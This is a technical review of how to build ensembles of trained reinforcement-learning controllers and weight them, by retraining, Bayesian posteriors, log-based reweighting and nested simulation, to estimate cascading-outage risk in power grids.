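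Tests under normal conditions remove few of the policies that fail only in emergencies. If 20 of 100 training runs produce policies that are bad at everyday operation and 10 produce policies that fail only in a cascade, an everyday test removes the 20 and leaves the 10. The share of emergency-only failures then rises from 10% to 12.5%. In a real case, the taxi policies of Gross and colleagues that passed the five-job test still behaved very differently at seven jobs.

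### What each source of variation represents

Each part of the training recipe that the analyst varies represents a different kind of ignorance. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, groups the reasons for this multiplicity of models by what would remove them. More data removes the multiplicity caused by small, noisy samples, but it does not help when the problem has several equally good solutions or when an important variable is missing from the data. Other differences come from training choices, and the developer of a deployed controller could often resolve these by telling the analyst which choices were made.

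The developer cannot predict what a given seed will produce before the training run. The seed's role depends on the training recipe. In Cowling's robot-arm experiments, it set the initial weights of policies trained from scratch, but for pretrained policies it set only the order of the data and some random noise. Some software uses separate seeds for separate purposes. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of systems with several learning agents, uses one set of seeds to generate about 12,000 training worlds and another seed to control the initial weights, the exploratory actions and the order of the data. An analyst can therefore change the training worlds without changing the network's initial weights, or vice versa.

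The developer's training set is one of many that could have been collected. If the cases come from a simulator, the analyst can generate a new set for each training run. If they come from a fixed archive, the usual substitute is the *bootstrap*, which draws a dataset of the same size from the archive with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all.

**Settings and reward weights.** The analyst does not know the settings and reward weights, but somebody chose them and probably wrote them down. The reward weights reflect the developer's priorities. For instance, a developer who penalises line switching more heavily will probably get a more passive grid agent.

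**Training simulator.** The analyst may not know how the developer modelled the grid. The training simulator serves a different purpose from the simulator in the risk estimate, and using one program for both can hide failures. A policy may learn a trick that works only because of a quirk in the training simulator, as the peg-droppers did. If the risk estimate uses the same simulator, the trick will work there too and be mistaken for skill.

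**Software.** A vendor's document may name the algorithm and all its main settings without fully specifying the training recipe, because popular algorithms have many implementations. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari video games, using the same settings throughout and five runs for each pairing of game and implementation. Half of the runs with three of the implementations beat a professional human player's score, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with the other two.

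Even the three better implementations differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced part of this to different limits on game length, a default setting in a separate software library. In the game Atlantis, agents trained with one implementation averaged 2.09 million points, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 million for the other two. When that implementation used the same limit as the others, its average fell to 0.85 million. Longer games leave more time to score, so the original gap may exaggerate the difference in skill. Matching the limit removed the significant differences in three of the nine games, but the differences in the other six remain unexplained.

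Changing the software can also change research findings. When Hundal and colleagues repeated an earlier study of another algorithm, DDPG, with a different implementation, two of the three findings they checked no longer held. An analyst who knows only that a controller uses PPO could train 50 policies with one library and miss this kind of variation, because all 50 would share that library's defaults.

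A controller that the operator retrains regularly is a series of policies, and the analyst may not know which one will be in service when a fault occurs.

### Training randomness and data sampling

Changing the seed is easy, so many ensembles vary nothing else. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much such an ensemble leaves out. They studied classifiers in *deep ensembles*, sets of networks with the same design and training data but different seeds.

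Their measure of disagreement uses entropy, $H$, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. Let $\hat p(D,s)$ be the class probabilities from a network trained on dataset $D$ with seed $s$. The epistemic uncertainty about one test case is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}[\hat p\,]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{D,s}\big[H(\hat p)\big].$$

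This is zero when all the networks agree. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_D[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p\,])]$ splits it into two parts:

$$I = \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_D\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p\,]\big) - \mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p\,])\big]}_{\text{data sampling}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat p\,]) - \mathbb{E}_s[H(\hat p)]\big]}_{\text{training randomness}}.$$

For example, suppose there are two possible datasets and two seeds, all equally likely, and each network chooses between opening a line and waiting. On dataset A, one seed produces a network that always opens the line and the other produces one that always waits. On dataset B, both networks always open it. The average probability of opening is 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Training randomness accounts for 0.5 bits (the average of 1 bit on dataset A and 0 on B), and data sampling accounts for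 the other 0.31. An analyst who had only dataset B and varied only the seed would find no uncertainty.

Jain and Bates had one real dataset per task, so they made new versions by giving the training examples random weights. They trained a deep ensemble on each version. For three of their four tasks, they trained networks with 25 seeds on each of 25 versions, plus 25 networks on the original data, or 650 per task. For the fourth, ImageNet, they used ensembles of 10 networks.

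| Task | Training examples | Data sampling relative to training randomness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 |

Training randomness accounted for the larger part of the epistemic uncertainty in every task, and an ordinary deep ensemble measured it fairly accurately. By these ratios, an ensemble that varies only the seed omits about 10% of the epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the skin lesions. It also omits any uncertainty from settings, simulators and software, which the experiment held fixed.

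Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. That advice suits a system that averages its members' predictions, but a grid operator who deploys a single policy uses only one member. For that operator, training more copies gives a better estimate of how much the policies vary but doesn't reduce the variation.

Results from chemistry suggest that data sampling can matter more than the random seed. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on bootstrapped versions of nine datasets, mostly to predict properties of drug molecules. On average, two networks trained for the same task differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

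The seed probably did not cause most of the disagreement, because averaging five networks with different seeds did little to stabilize the predictions. On eight of the nine datasets, it changed the rate of disagreement by at most 0.6 percentage points. Averaging five networks trained on different bootstrapped datasets cut the rate by 40% to 54%.

Part of the conflict between the two studies may come from dataset size. The chemistry datasets had 304 to 4,658 training examples, and the smallest dataset in Jain and Bates's study also had the largest share from data sampling. But when Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 2,500 images, the ratio was still only 0.21. The resampling method also matters. An ordinary bootstrap leaves out about 37% of the examples each time, and when Jain and Bates used it in place of random weights, the ratio for the full CIFAR-10 dataset rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

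An analyst should therefore vary both the random seed and the training data between runs. This adds little work when the agent learns in a simulator, which can generate a new set of cascades for each run.

Prastalo and Jablonka also found that disagreement between retrained models can be concentrated in the rarer class. On one dataset where 30% of the molecules were positive, retraining changed 25.1% of the predictions for positive molecules and 8.2% for negative ones. A grid agent that nearly always does nothing has a similar imbalance, so its rare decisions to open a line may be the ones that change most when it is retrained.

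### Retraining and policy churn

If an operator trains each version of a controller from scratch, the analyst can use separate training runs on the new data as candidates for the next version. If the operator instead continues from the current weights, the analyst should too. An analyst with access to the current policy can apply the planned update to it many times with different seeds. Without access, the analyst has to update each candidate for the current policy separately.

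A policy can have a good average score after an update and still behave differently than before. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines *predictive churn* as the share of cases on which the old and new models give different predictions. If the old model is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%, the churn in a yes-or-no task can be as low as 1% or as high as 19%. It reaches 19% if the new model corrects all of the old model's errors (10% of cases) and makes new errors on another 9%. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam and Haibe-Kains, 2023) treats churn as a routine problem with deployed models, since even an update that improves accuracy can cause errors on cases the old model got right.

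Reinforcement learning has its own version, *policy churn*, which is rapid change in the policy's preferred action during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it in agents that estimate the value of every action and prefer the one with the highest estimate. On Atari games, a single update to the network's weights changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The median estimate from more than 50 specialists they had surveyed was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when the score had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

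Churn happens because a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update based on a few states also changes the output for others. When Schaul and colleagues froze all but the last layer, churn dropped sharply. Churn was higher where the two best actions had similar estimated values, so many of the changes may do little harm.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn for any network $f$ whose weights change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$:

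$$\mathcal{C}_f(\theta, \theta', B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} d\big(f_{\theta'}(x), f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $B$ is a set of reference inputs that were not in the batch used for the update, and $d$ measures how far the output moved. If a risk analyst used a fixed set of emergency states as $B$, the formula would measure how much an update on ordinary data changes the controller's behaviour in emergencies. Schaul and colleagues' Atari figures do not measure this, because they describe churn on states from the agents' own recorded play.

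The stopping point of training is another source of variation, because two policies saved one update apart can have the same score but rank different actions highest in one state out of twenty. If the analyst does not know when the developer stopped training, the ensemble should include policies saved at several points late in each run.

### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Training 50 policies separately takes 50 times as much compute as training one. Gillis and Trappenberg review several ways to get many networks from about one training run. Most of these methods were designed to identify when a classifier's predictions may be wrong.

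| Method | Training cost | How similar the members are |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | One full run per member | Least similar, as different seeds usually lead to distinct solutions |
| Saved checkpoints | One run | Similar, as all lie on one training path |
| Dropout | One run | Highly correlated variants of one network |
| BatchEnsemble | About one run | Nearly identical |
| Shared body, separate heads | Slightly more than one run | Differ only in their last layers |

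An ensemble of similar policies understates the variance in cascade probability. Suppose this probability has variance $\sigma^2$ across separately trained policies, and any two members of an ensemble built with less compute have correlation $\rho$. The expected variance among the members is then $(1 - \rho)\,\sigma^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$ the ensemble shows, on average, a tenth of the true variance, and adding more members of the same kind does not correct this.

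*Dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units, so each selection gives a slightly different network. It usually makes a new selection for every prediction. In a cascade simulation, this would produce one controller that behaves randomly from step to step, so the analyst would have to keep the same selection throughout a cascade and across cascades. Dropout may also miss unfamiliar situations. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), bootstrap-based ensembles reliably distinguished unfamiliar states from familiar ones, but dropout did not.

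BatchEnsemble stores one shared table of weights per layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers that rescale it. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, five separate networks need 327,680 weights, while a five-member BatchEnsemble needs 68,096. However, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that the members had almost the same weights and gave almost the same predictions.

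In a shared-body ensemble, one network processes the input and several small "heads" each turn the result into an output. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this design in a model that predicts a robot's motion, measuring overconfidence as the model's error divided by the spread among its members. Five independently trained networks were less overconfident than the three shared-body models they were compared with, each of which had five heads. The test used only four recorded trajectories, and some of the improvement may have come from smaller errors rather than a more realistic spread.

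Saved checkpoints are the most useful of these for a policy ensemble, because the deployed controller could be one of them. Checkpoints from a single run show the effect of the stopping point but not of the seed, so an analyst needs several separate runs with a few checkpoints from each. The checkpoints from each run should split that run's weight, so that the run with the most checkpoints doesn't dominate the ensemble.

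### Weighting recipes

When the analyst does not know which recipe the developer used, the weights have two levels. Each recipe $r$ gets a probability $P(r)$, and the policies trained with it divide that probability among themselves. If $n_r$ policies from recipe $r$ survive the acceptance test and nothing else separates them, each gets

$$w = \frac{P(r \mid \text{accepted})}{n_r}.$$

Without this step, the number of training runs would set the probabilities. An analyst with 40 policies from a low-compute recipe and 10 from a high-compute one would treat the low-compute recipe as four times as likely.

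The acceptance test can also be evidence about the recipe, depending on how the developer used it. Suppose two recipes seem equally likely at first, and that 90% of the policies from recipe A pass the test but only 30% from recipe B. If the developer trained one policy and it passed, the probability of recipe A rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

If the developer was going to retrain until a policy passed, either recipe would eventually have produced an accepted policy, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 each.

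An analyst can base the starting probability of each recipe on the vendor's earlier products, its published work and the popularity of different software libraries, and refine it later with operating logs. Equal probabilities are a common fallback, but they depend on how the analyst draws up the list of recipes. With two recipes on the list, splitting one into two slightly different versions raises its share from one half to two thirds.

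Reporting the result for each recipe as well as the weighted average is therefore useful. If policies from recipe A have an average cascade probability of 0.02 and those from recipe B 0.20, equal weights give 0.11, which describes neither well. Any other weights give an average between 0.02 and 0.20. If the operator would make the same decision at both ends of that range, the choice of weights does not affect it. If not, finding out which recipe the vendor used may be more useful than another hundred training runs.

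## Inferring a distribution over policies from data

Retraining shows what a recipe can produce, but it ignores any data on the grid or on the controller's past decisions. Bayesian methods use such data. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data, and updates it with Bayes's rule. When the distribution is over policies, the result is a *policy posterior*:

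$$P(\pi \mid D) \propto P(\pi)\, P(D \mid \pi).$$

Here $D$ is the data, and $P(D \mid \pi)$, the likelihood, is the probability of getting that data if policy $\pi$ is in control. The sign $\propto$ means the analyst still has to rescale the results to add up to 1.

An analyst can build a distribution over policies in three ways: treat the environment as unknown and assume the controller is optimal for it, estimate the policy's weights from logged decisions, or reweight a fixed list of candidate policies. Researchers developed these methods for exploration, robotics and games, not for estimating cascade risk.

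### The best policy for an uncertain environment

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, studied an agent that does not know how its environment responds to its actions or what rewards it gives. The agent has a prior over complete environments. At the start of each episode, it draws one environment from its current posterior and computes the policy that would be optimal there. It therefore picks each policy with the posterior probability that the policy is optimal. It follows the chosen policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior. Posterior sampling dates from 1933, and Strens later applied it to reinforcement learning.

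Osband and colleagues wanted efficient exploration, and they proved that the agent's expected loss of reward, compared with the optimal policy, grows only about as fast as the square root of time. A risk analyst can use the same draws for another purpose. Write $\mu$ for the unknown features of the environment and $\pi^*_\mu$ for the best policy given those features. Then

$$P(\pi \mid D) = \int \mathbf{1}[\pi = \pi^*_\mu]\; p(\mu \mid D)\, d\mu,$$

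which is the total probability of the environments in which $\pi$ is best. Suppose the lines in a grid trip at a low overload with probability 0.7, in which case the best policy opens a line early, and at a high overload with probability 0.3, in which case the best policy waits. The early-opening policy then has probability 0.7.

*Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) approximates this distribution when the environment can be simulated but its likelihood can't be written down, as is common with complex simulators. The algorithm simulates histories under many values of $\mu$, favours the values whose histories resemble the real one, and finds the optimal policy under each remaining value.

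They tested it on a simulated clinical trial with 48 patients. The remission rate was $\mu_0 = 0.3$ on placebo and $\mu_1 = 0.8$ on the treatment, which also had a side effect that cost 0.14 units of reward on average. Their definition of "optimal" includes a bonus for randomness, so the best policy gives the treatment with probability

$$\pi^*_\mu = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\mu_1 - 0.14 - \mu_0)\big)}.$$

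This is 0.59 at the true remission rates. It would be 0.54 if the rates differed by 0.3 instead of 0.5, so uncertainty about the treatment leads to uncertainty about the policy. The algorithm's posterior was close to the exact one but slightly too narrow. Masini and colleagues attribute the narrowness to processing the patients one at a time. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in sequence, so an approximation error seems more likely.

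Larger problems can't be solved exactly for every draw, so in *Dynamic Treatment on Networks*, Nar, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for each draw instead. In each period, their planner picks one group in a social network and promotes a product to one of its members, and adoption then spreads between neighbours. They estimated the spread from a single recorded history, took 20 draws from the posterior of its parameters, and trained one neural network per draw, which took about 20 minutes in all. The test networks came from real villages in India, but the spread on them was simulated.

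The 20 agents made nearly the same choices at first, picking the groups where adoption spreads fastest. Once those groups were saturated, the agents' choices diverged. Nar and colleagues interpret the divergence as a warning that the decision is sensitive to uncertainty in the parameters. But each parameter draw had only one agent, so some of the divergence may come from randomness in training. Training several agents per draw, each with a different seed, would separate the two causes. Of these studies, this one models the process most like a cascade, but adoption passes only between neighbours, while an outage can overload a distant line.

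The main weakness of this construction is that it assumes an optimal controller, and trained controllers are not optimal. On the 186-line grid of Sami and colleagues, five of six trained agents did worse than no control. An agent that was optimal at limiting cascades would do at least as well as no control, since it could always choose to do nothing.

Assuming optimality also removes the uncertainty that a policy ensemble is supposed to represent. As data on the environment accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one environment and therefore, apart from ties, on one policy. Gross and colleagues knew the rules of their taxi environment exactly, yet networks trained there with different seeds behaved very differently at seven jobs. Optimal solutions suit a controller that computes the best plan from an estimated model. For a controller trained by trial and error, an analyst should follow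 Nar and colleagues and run the actual training procedure in each sampled environment.

If the analyst draws a grid, finds the best policy for it and then simulates cascades on that same grid, the estimated risk will be too low because every controller is perfectly matched to its grid. In the algorithm of Osband and colleagues, the agent finds the best policy for a sampled environment but acts in the real one. An analyst can reproduce this mismatch by drawing two grids independently, one for training the controller and one for simulating the cascade. The training draw should reflect what the developer knew at the time, which may be less than the analyst knows now.

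### Learning the policy from logged decisions

With an operating log, the analyst can drop the assumption of optimality and ask which policies would have made the logged decisions. Suppose the log gives the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at each of $T$ steps, and that the analyst models the controller as a neural network with weights $\theta$. Then

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

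The terms for the grid's physics drop out of the formula because the next state depends on the action, not on the policy that chose it. The remaining uncertainty is about the logged controller, however good or bad it is.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, worked out the case with a finite number of states. They start with a prior that treats all policies as equally likely. If the log contains $N(s)$ visits to state $s$, and the controller took action $a$ on $N(s,a)$ of them, the average of the posterior is

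$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + 1}{N(s) + A},$$

where $A$ is the number of available actions. The agent on the 46-line grid has 47 actions, since it can open any line or do nothing. If a state appears 100 times in the log and the agent did nothing every time, the formula gives a probability of 101/147, or 0.69, to doing nothing. Ordinary imitation, which copies the logged frequencies, would give 1. The other 0.31 comes from the prior, which has the same effect as 47 extra observations, one of each action. In a state that never appears in the log, all 47 actions get the same probability, so the log has no influence at all.

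Wagenmaker and colleagues wanted a single robot policy that tries a range of actions, because such a policy is easier to improve by further training. Averaging the action probabilities over the posterior is fine for this purpose. A risk analyst should instead draw complete policies from the posterior and keep each one fixed, because averaging can give the wrong cascade probability. In the finite case, the analyst draws each state's action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $N(s,a) + 1$.

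Such draws treat every state separately, so a policy might open line 12 at a loading of 119% and line 30 at 120%. A neural network is more realistic because it usually acts similarly in similar states. But far from the logged states, its behaviour depends on its design and the prior over its weights, and the analyst's network may extrapolate quite differently from the vendor's.

To estimate the posterior spread for their robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained several networks on bootstrapped versions of the data. They justify this by a simple case in which the demonstrator's actions in a state follow a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown mean, whose prior variance is 1. After $n$ logged actions, the posterior variance of the mean is

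$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n}.$$

They prove that an analyst can draw exactly from this posterior by adding random noise to every logged action and refitting the mean while pulling it towards a random draw from the prior. They found that the bootstrap usually worked better than adding noise. But their goal was better robot training, so this does not mean that the bootstrap gives a more accurate spread.

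The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty about a controller that seldom acts. If the controller did nothing on all 100 visits to a state, every resampled log will record only inaction there, so the ensemble will show no uncertainty about that state, whereas the formula above leaves a probability of 0.31 for other actions.

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ensemble on a laboratory robot. It trains 15 imitation policies, each with its own seed and a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, and describes the ensemble as an approximate Bayesian posterior over the policy's parameters. A rule-based controller takes over when the policies disagree for long enough.

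The spread among these policies may be a good alarm, but it is hard to interpret as a posterior. Each policy saw only a quarter of the data, which widens the spread. If the policies were simple averages, their variance would be about three times that of averages from a full bootstrap. But a program generated all 4,000 demonstrations from 10 human ones, so the data contain less information about human behaviour than their number suggests, which makes the spread too narrow. Jones and colleagues could still use the spread because they calibrated the switching threshold on recorded runs, but a risk estimate has no such correction.

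### Approximating a posterior over network weights

Nobody can compute $p(\theta \mid D)$ exactly for a neural network, because normalizing it requires integrating over every possible setting of the weights, of which there may be hundreds of thousands. Gillis and Trappenberg review the usual approximations.

Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates the posterior most faithfully. It takes random steps through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This requires a lot of computation for large networks, but researchers have done it for some as a reference and found that less computationally demanding methods often give substantially different results.

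*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts the means and variances of $q$ to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D))$. This doubles the number of quantities to learn, since every weight has a mean and a variance.

The *Laplace approximation* starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and sets its width from the curvature of the posterior at that point:

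$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2_\theta \log p(\theta \mid D)\,\Big|_{\theta = \hat\theta}.$$

The Laplace approximation gives a weight a small variance if the curvature is high, meaning that small changes in the weight make the fit much worse. Practitioners often apply it to the last layer only, which takes little compute but leaves out uncertainty about what the earlier layers have learned.

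Dropout also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which leaving it on after training amounts to variational inference with a particular $q$. The amount of uncertainty then depends on the dropout rate, which the developer may have chosen for other reasons.

Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout all tend to describe only one peak of the posterior, but a large network's posterior has many, each a different way of fitting the data. If the posterior of a single weight has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, its variance is 4.01. A normal distribution fitted to either peak has a variance of only 0.01 and misses the other solution. For a controller, the missed solution might be a policy that behaves the same as the fitted one in normal operation but differently in a cascade.

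### Whether an ensemble is a posterior

Separately trained networks usually end up at different peaks, which is the main argument for treating an ensemble as an approximate posterior. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) writes the ensemble as

$$\hat p(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta(\theta - \theta_m),$$

where $\delta$ is a point mass, so each of the $M$ trained networks has probability $1/M$ and all other settings of the weights have none.

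The opposing view is that training does not sample from the posterior. Suppose one peak of the posterior holds 90% of the probability and another holds 10%, but training from random initial weights reaches each half the time. The ensemble will weight them equally however many networks it contains. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of uncertainty in El Niño forecasts, concludes for a similar reason that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) says the method is "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method", but grants that enough varied networks may approximate the posterior decently.

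One way to repair the theory is to use *anchored ensembles*, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe. Training pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior, much as in Wagenmaker and colleagues' exact result for the normal distribution. But *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports that ensembles with convergence guarantees do not predict better than ordinary ones. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compared ordinary ensembles with more elaborate samplers on networks that make predictions from tables of data. The ordinary ensemble achieved most of the attainable improvement with the same amount of computation at prediction time.

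These results are less relevant to a risk estimate than they seem, because they score the averaged prediction of all the networks, while an operator installs only one policy. Jain and Bates take a frequentist view, in which an ensemble measures how much the result would vary across repeated training runs. They also cite older work that uses the bootstrap to generate posterior samples, so the frequentist and Bayesian views are closer than the dispute suggests.

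The frequentist view is right for a controller that somebody will train by a known recipe. In the example with two peaks, the next training run is equally likely to end at either, so the 50–50 split is correct and the exact posterior's 90–10 split would be wrong. The ensemble is a direct sample of what the recipe produces. It is not a posterior, because it does not account for what the installed controller has done. If there is an operating log, the analyst can use the ensemble as a prior and update it with the log.

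### Reweighting a list of candidates

Give each candidate policy $i$ a prior weight $w_i$. After $T$ logged actions, its new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j w_j \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses this formula for agents that must predict other agents. It treats each candidate as a program that takes the history so far and gives a probability for every possible next action. The candidates can come from experts, old data or, as here, retraining. Since every candidate is a complete policy, it also makes predictions for situations that have not yet occurred.

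Suppose three candidate policies start out equally likely, and we have 20 logged actions. The first two policies give each logged action a probability of 0.9, and the third gives it 0.6. The likelihood is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ under each of the first two and $0.6^{20} \approx 0.00004$ under the third. The third policy's weight is therefore $(0.6/0.9)^{20}$, or about 0.0003, times that of each of the others. The first two each have a weight of almost exactly 0.5, even if they would act very differently in an emergency.

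The formula's accuracy depends on which policies are on the list. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the predictions eventually become correct, provided that the true policy is on the list with a positive prior weight and stays in control throughout. An analyst's list of retrained networks will not include the true policy, because none of them will be an exact copy of the vendor's network.

When no candidate matches the controller exactly, a trivial difference in fit can decide between them if the log is long. A controller that makes one decision per second makes 86,400 a day. If one candidate gives each logged action a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.998, the first candidate's likelihood after one day is more than $10^{37}$ times the second's. The analyst would then rely entirely on the first candidate's emergency behaviour because of a tiny difference in routine operation. Raising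 the likelihoods to a power below 1 weakens this effect, though the analyst has to use judgement to choose the power.

A change of policy during the log causes a different failure. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which a player switches at random between a policy that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. Once both actions have occurred, each candidate policy has given probability zero to an action that the player took, so both weights are zero and the formula is undefined. Retraining the controller halfway through the log could have the same effect, so the analyst should split the log at every update.

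Albrecht and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities over time instead of multiplying them, which allows for switching between policies but can converge to the wrong distribution. If the true policy always chooses A and its only rival chooses A or B at random, multiplication eventually moves all the weight to the true policy, but addition leaves a third of it on the rival however many actions are observed.

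### What logs of normal operation leave open

The tie in the example is a general result. For any two candidates,

$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'} = \frac{w_1}{w_2} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_2(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If two candidate policies act alike in every logged state, each factor in the likelihood ratio is 1, and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. Ten more years of the same kind of log would not change it. If the prior weights are about equal and the candidates have conditional cascade probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, the estimate stays near 0.255, and a different prior would give a different estimate. The network that imitates logged decisions has the same problem, since two settings of its parameters that agree in every logged state have equal likelihoods.

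The convergence theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it concerns predictions of what actually happens next and gives no time by which they become correct. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player cooperates as long as its opponent does. After a betrayal, it permanently stops cooperating with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. If the opponent never betrays it, both types behave identically and the observer learns nothing about the player's type. If the first betrayal ends the cooperation, the probability of the second type rises from a prior of 0.5 to 0.83 and stays there, because both types act the same way for the rest of the game.

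Data from a single emergency can distinguish between candidate policies that years of routine data cannot tell apart. Suppose two candidates have equal weights of 0.5, and in some emergency state the first opens line 12 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If the real controller opens line 12, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

Real emergencies are rare, but the analyst may not have to wait for one. A vendor that will not release the weights might still agree to run the controller offline on a list of emergency states. The analyst can choose the states in which the candidate policies disagree most. In the example, the controller's response to one such state would lower the estimated cascade probability from 0.255 to 0.059.

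## Carrying the ensemble through a cascade simulation

Each policy in an ensemble has its own conditional cascade probability $p_i$. To estimate these probabilities and how much they differ, the analyst runs an outer loop over the policies and an inner loop that simulates many cascades under each one.

Simulation researchers call this *nested simulation*. *Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method* (Feng and Song, 2020) describes two established uses. In the first, a bank's outer loop draws a possible future for the markets, and its inner loop estimates the portfolio's expected loss in that future. In the second, analysts are unsure of a simulation's input parameters, so the outer loop draws a set of parameters and the inner loop simulates the system with them. A policy ensemble fits the second use, with a trained network in place of the parameters.

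### The two loops

1. Draw policy $i$ from the ensemble with a probability equal to its weight $w_i$.
2. Draw the chance conditions for one event, such as demand, generation and any equipment faults that come with the initiating event.
3. Simulate the cascade to its end. At each stage, pass the state of the grid to policy $i$, carry out its action, recalculate the power flows and draw the next outages.
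4. Record $X_{ij} = 1$ if the $j$-th cascade under policy $i$ exceeds the stated size, and $X_{ij} = 0$ if not.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ cascades under the same policy. The share that exceeds the stated size, $\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j X_{ij}$, is the estimate of $p_i$.
6. Return to step 1 for the next policy, and stop after $K$ policies.

With a small ensemble, using every policy once and weighting the results is better than drawing policies at random, because random draws may miss a policy. Drawing policies by weight and then weighting the results counts the weights twice.

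The inner loop is standard in grid studies. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes it for a grid without a learned controller. The share of simulations in which customers lose more than a given amount of power is an unbiased estimate of the probability of such a loss.

Guo and colleagues treat a cascade as a Markov chain, in which the next stage depends only on the current state. When an unknown policy is in control, this is true only if the state identifies the policy. Software that saves a half-finished cascade and resumes it later therefore has to save which policy was in control, or it may finish the cascade under a different one.

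The outer loop can also sample other epistemic unknowns. If the analyst is unsure at what overload the lines trip, each outer draw can include a policy and a trip setting, which both stay fixed throughout the inner loop.

### The mean and the between-policy variance

The average cascade probability over the ensemble is

$$\bar p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i,$$

which is the probability that the next event cascades, given what the analyst knows. The between-policy variance is

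$$V = \sum_i w_i\,(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

Its square root is a standard deviation on the same scale as $\bar p$, so it is easier to interpret.

The law of total variance splits the variance of a single outcome $X$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(1 - p_i)}_{\text{chance, with the policy known}} + \underbrace{V}_{\text{which policy}}.$$

Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, interprets the second part as the average amount by which the variance would fall if the analyst learned the unknown quantity, which here is the identity of the policy. Since $X$ is either 0 or 1, the total variance is always $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$, which depends only on the mean. For a given mean, differences between policies affect only how the total is split between the two parts.

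The five taxi policies of Gross and colleagues are a convenient toy example because their exact success probabilities are known. On the seven-job task, they fail with probabilities 1, 0, 1, 0.824 and 0.06. With equal weights, the mean is 0.577 and the total variance is 0.577 × 0.423, or about 0.244. The between-policy variance is about 0.204, so 84% of the total comes from not knowing which policy is in use. Identifying the policy would reduce the variance to 0.040 on average.

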